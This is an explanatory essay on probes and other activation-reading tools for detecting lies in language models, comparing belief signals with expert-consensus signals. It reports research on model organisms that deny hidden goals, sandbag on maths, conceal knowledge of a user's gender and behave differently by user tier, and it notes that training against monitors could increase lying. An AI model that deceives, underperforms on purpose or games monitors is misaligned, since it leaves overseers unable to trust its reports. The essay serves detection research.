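Researchers already use activations to check whether models are honest. A common starting point is a 2025 study by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained linear probes on activations from prompts that told a model to be honest or to deceive, and reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated this work and found an error in the released code that set the probe's threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent.

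Newer probes read several layers at once and are trained on far more varied lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues designed theirs to detect "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements the model believes are false. By this definition, a true statement can count as a knowing falsehood, as when the physician blamed contaminated water without believing it.

Other tools turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers can't check a description directly, because nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes. They instead judge the description by how well the second copy can rebuild the activation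 from it. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

Even if the second copy rebuilds an activation accurately, the description may not distinguish what the model believes from what experts agree on. If "the model thinks this is false" and "experts reject this" apply to nearly the same activations in training, the second copy could rebuild the activation about equally well from either description.

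These tools are becoming more important because developers can learn less from what models write. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text in some of its monitors, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

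### If the signal follows endorsement only

A monitor that tracked only expert endorsement would flag claims that experts reject and pass claims that they accept, whatever the model believed. This would be a problem for a developer that wants its model to think for itself. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason. Claude should also match its confidence to the evidence, even where this conflicts with official scientific bodies. The monitor would flag a model that followed these instructions when it disagreed with experts, but would pass one that repeated the accepted view to avoid an argument, which Anthropic considers a breach of honesty.

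Suppose a research assistant makes 1,000 claims, 50 of them against expert consensus. It believes 40 of these 50 and is lying about the other 10. Of the 950 claims that fit the consensus, it believes 930 and is lying about 20, perhaps because its user prefers the accepted view. For simplicity, assume that everything the assistant believes is true, so a truth signal would also measure its beliefs.

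| Claims | Number | Consensus signal | Belief signal | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the consensus, and the assistant believes them | 930 | True | True | Yes |
| Fit the consensus, but the assistant disbelieves them | 20 | True | False | No |
| Go against the consensus, but the assistant believes them | 40 | False | True | Yes |
| Go against the consensus, and the assistant disbelieves them | 10 | False | False | No |

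A monitor that follows the consensus signal flags 50 of the 1,000 claims, but 40 of these are false alarms and only 10 are lies. It misses the other 20 lies, all of which are false claims that experts accept. Yet it classifies 940 claims correctly, an accuracy of 94 percent.

The damage could grow if the developer trained the assistant to avoid flags. The assistant could do this most easily by no longer contradicting experts. It would then state the accepted view on all 50 disputed points, including the 40 where it believes the experts are wrong. The monitor would raise no flags, but the number of lies would rise from 30 to 60.

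### If there are two signals

If the model represents belief and consensus separately, a monitor can use both. How well it does depends on the rule for combining them:

| The monitor flags a claim when | Lies caught | Lies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The consensus signal reads "false" | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| The belief signal reads "false" | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Either signal reads "false" | 30 | 0 | 40 |
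| Both signals read "false" | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The two signals disagree on 60 of the 1,000 claims, and a human reviewer could check those much faster than the full set. But the reviewer has to know which signal measures belief. If the reviewer mixes the two up, the 40 sincere objections will look like lies and the 20 lies will look like sincere agreement. Accuracy on ordinary claims does little to show which signal measures belief, because even the other one is correct 94 percent of the time.

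Canavan and colleagues tried finding several prominent signals without labels and combining them, in case one was the right one. This only partly made up for the performance lost to misleading features. A better approach would be to check which signal agrees with the model's practical estimates and changes when the model receives new evidence.

Real probes would also make ordinary mistakes. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false statements by agents that use software tools. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 percent of cases at a threshold that allowed 2 percent false alarms, and 18.9 percent at one that allowed 1 percent. At the first threshold, a belief monitor for the research assistant would catch 17 of the 30 lies with about 19 false alarms. At the second, it would catch six with about ten false alarms. These estimates are rough because the study counted false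 alarms per turn and detections per transcript.

The same study shows how a detector can succeed without reading the speaker's beliefs. A Gemini agent produced the transcripts, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. The probe could therefore detect only what GLM-4.7-Flash could work out from the text. This is useful for catching an agent that misreports a test result visible in the transcript, but it could not reveal a belief that Gemini left no sign of in the transcript.

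### If ordinary probes return a mixture

A probe that mixes truth with endorsement makes most of its errors on claims where the two conflict, and moving the threshold may not help. In the earlier made-up example, false claims that experts endorsed scored higher than true claims they rejected, so no single threshold can classify both groups correctly.

A developer could easily miss this. If 1 percent of routine claims are conflicting items, a random validation set of 200 claims contains two on average and has a 13 percent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing none. To collect 50 conflicting items by random sampling, the developer would need to check about 5,000 claims.

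Common ways of establishing what a model believes make items on which it disagrees with authorities even rarer. For their test of lies told on instruction, Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie. Those correct answers are reasonable evidence of what the model believes, but the filter discards every question on which the model's view differs from the answer key. Hollinsworth and colleagues assume that any competent model believes well-known facts, so they don't need to test each model separately. Neither procedure is likely to include a claim on which the model has good reason to disagree with experts.

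Canavan and colleagues make a related criticism of the datasets used to test methods that work without reliable labels. These datasets often have no feature more prominent to the model than truth, but human beliefs might be more prominent in real tasks. In one experiment, they asked the model whether online comments had a particular feature, such as being sexually explicit. When the comments also varied in toxicity, most methods detected toxicity instead.

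This problem is easier to fix than one where the signal follows only endorsement, because the information about truth is still in the model. Developers could retrain the probe on a balanced set of claims like the one in the proposed tests, and separately report its false-alarm rate on sincere dissent. For the research assistant, the consensus monitor's false-alarm rate is 4 percent across all honest claims but 100 percent on honest claims that contradict experts.

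### If no signal is stable

A probe's reading can depend on the context in which the model speaks. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer users towards an invented cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. The model did this only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. For free-tier users, it behaved like the original model.

| User | AUROC for denials of the Bird Labs goal | Denials flagged, with 2 percent false alarms |
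|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free tier | 0.75 | 2% |

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona does not believe it has a hidden goal. If so, the low readings are correct, because the denial is sincere in that setting. But an auditor who tested the model only through a free account could wrongly conclude that it had no hidden goal in any setting. Or the probe may have failed to detect a belief that the model still had. We can't tell from the readings alone which explanation is right.

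Another of their models deliberately did badly on mathematics questions and denied it. The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on these denials, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. The model may have had no definite belief about its habit before the example appeared.

If readings change this much in general, a developer can trust a monitor only in settings like those used to calibrate it. As a safeguard, the developer could insert claims with known answers into the conversation and recheck the probe on them. These claims would need to be about the subject under discussion, because a check using capital cities would have missed the reversal in Lampinen and colleagues' conversation about chakras.

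### Is tracking consensus harmless?

A model that believes the expert consensus and repeats it is honest even when the experts are wrong, so a consensus probe gives the right result there. On most subjects a model has no better evidence than the experts do, so on this view, mistaking consensus for the model's belief matters only where models know more than experts.

The lies that worry safety researchers most tend to concern matters on which experts have no opinion, such as a model's own goals. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the probe still separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. A signal for expert opinion could not have distinguished them, so the probe must have relied on something else.

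Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" for lie detectors, which is that a detector can help auditors even if it picks up something that only tends to accompany lying. Auditors would treat a flag as a reason to look further and combine it with other evidence. A consensus probe could be good enough for this in a customer-service chatbot, which rarely has reason to contradict experts.

But in some cases AI systems have already found results that experts had not. If OpenAI's system had stated that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false while experts still accepted it, a consensus monitor would have flagged a true and well-supported claim. The monitor would also have passed a lie if the system had concealed its finding and affirmed the hypothesis. The faster multiplication algorithm raises the same problem.

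For this to happen, a model may only need evidence that experts have not yet used, even if it is no better than they are at mathematics. An assistant that analyses a hospital's unpublished trial data could be the first to have grounds for doubting a standard treatment. A model could also have read a trial that contradicts a guideline before the committee revises it. In both cases, people would consult the assistant partly to find out where accepted opinion is wrong, and a consensus monitor fails on those answers.

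A probe that detects hidden goals may not work on scientific claims, because it could rely on the model's belief when there is no expert opinion but give too much weight to consensus when there is one. The harmless-consensus argument therefore holds for many present uses but is weakest for research assistants. It also does not establish what Cooney and colleagues call the "strong hope", that a detector could support confident statements about a model's beliefs, such as a 95 percent probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

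### Testing detectors on models that believe otherwise

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which a model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues argue that many existing tests do not meet this standard. A model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the words as a reflex, so a detector that doesn't flag the statement may be right.

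Researchers often test detectors on "model organisms", which are models trained to have some hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of these and found limited evidence that the models had the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. One family was designed to underperform on purpose, but its creators wrote that the models probably did not think of themselves as doing so.

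Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models based on two versions of Qwen. Some learned that the user was a woman and that they should deny knowing it. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, one model used the feminine form "allée". When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning mentioned the user's gender both times. On new tasks where gender was relevant, the models based on the newer Qwen acted on the belief 78 percent of the time. This is much better evidence of belief than a false answer alone.

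The detectors did far worse on these models than on lies told on instruction:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies told on instruction | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read after the question "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the thresholds. The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest answers even though its threshold no longer separated them. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected examples in which that reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured this detector.

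Testing lie detectors is partly circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can test only with beliefs that some method can already reveal, and the lies they leave out may be the hardest to detect. Evidence from written reasoning may also become scarcer as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later obtained better results, mostly on models from the same study. Their probes had an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of eight models with hidden goals. But reading the activations added little in this test, because simply comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether it had been truthful worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

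In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) points out that a follow-up question changes the model's internal state, so the answer may reflect a judgement that did not exist before. In his example, a model agrees to choose a secret number and says only "DONE". If it later names seven, this does not show that it had already chosen seven. Similarly, a probe read after "Did you lie?" could detect a judgement that the model made only when asked.

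The wording of the question also matters. In another test, Hollinsworth and colleagues gave models an answer key that led them to change answers they had given ten times out of ten. They then asked each model whether it would have given the same answer without the key. The best probe was nearly perfect in most models, but even a model that trusted the key should recognise "Yes" as false, because the key did change its answer. The result therefore shows that the probe can detect a false statement about the key's influence, but not that the model disbelieved its new answer.

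None of these tests includes a model that has good evidence against an expert consensus, so a detector could pass all of them and still treat sincere dissent as lying. To test for this, researchers would need examples of all four kinds of claim in the research assistant's table, including honest disagreement with experts and dishonest agreement with them. They could train a model on the results of a trial that contradicts a guideline, then use its numerical estimates to check that it believes the trial. To elicit dishonest agreement, they would reward the model for supporting the guideline in some conversations.

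A false answer alone would still not show that the model was lying for the reward. Shkolnikov's example is a program that decides by one coin toss whether to trade on inside information and by another whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and then denies doing so, although nothing in the program aims to mislead anyone. He suggests comparing false statements that bring an advantage with those that do not. To test answers about the guideline, researchers could reward agreement with it in one set of conversations and disagreement in another. If the model supports the guideline equally often in both, the reward does not explain its answer, and researchers should not count that answer as a lie told for the reward.
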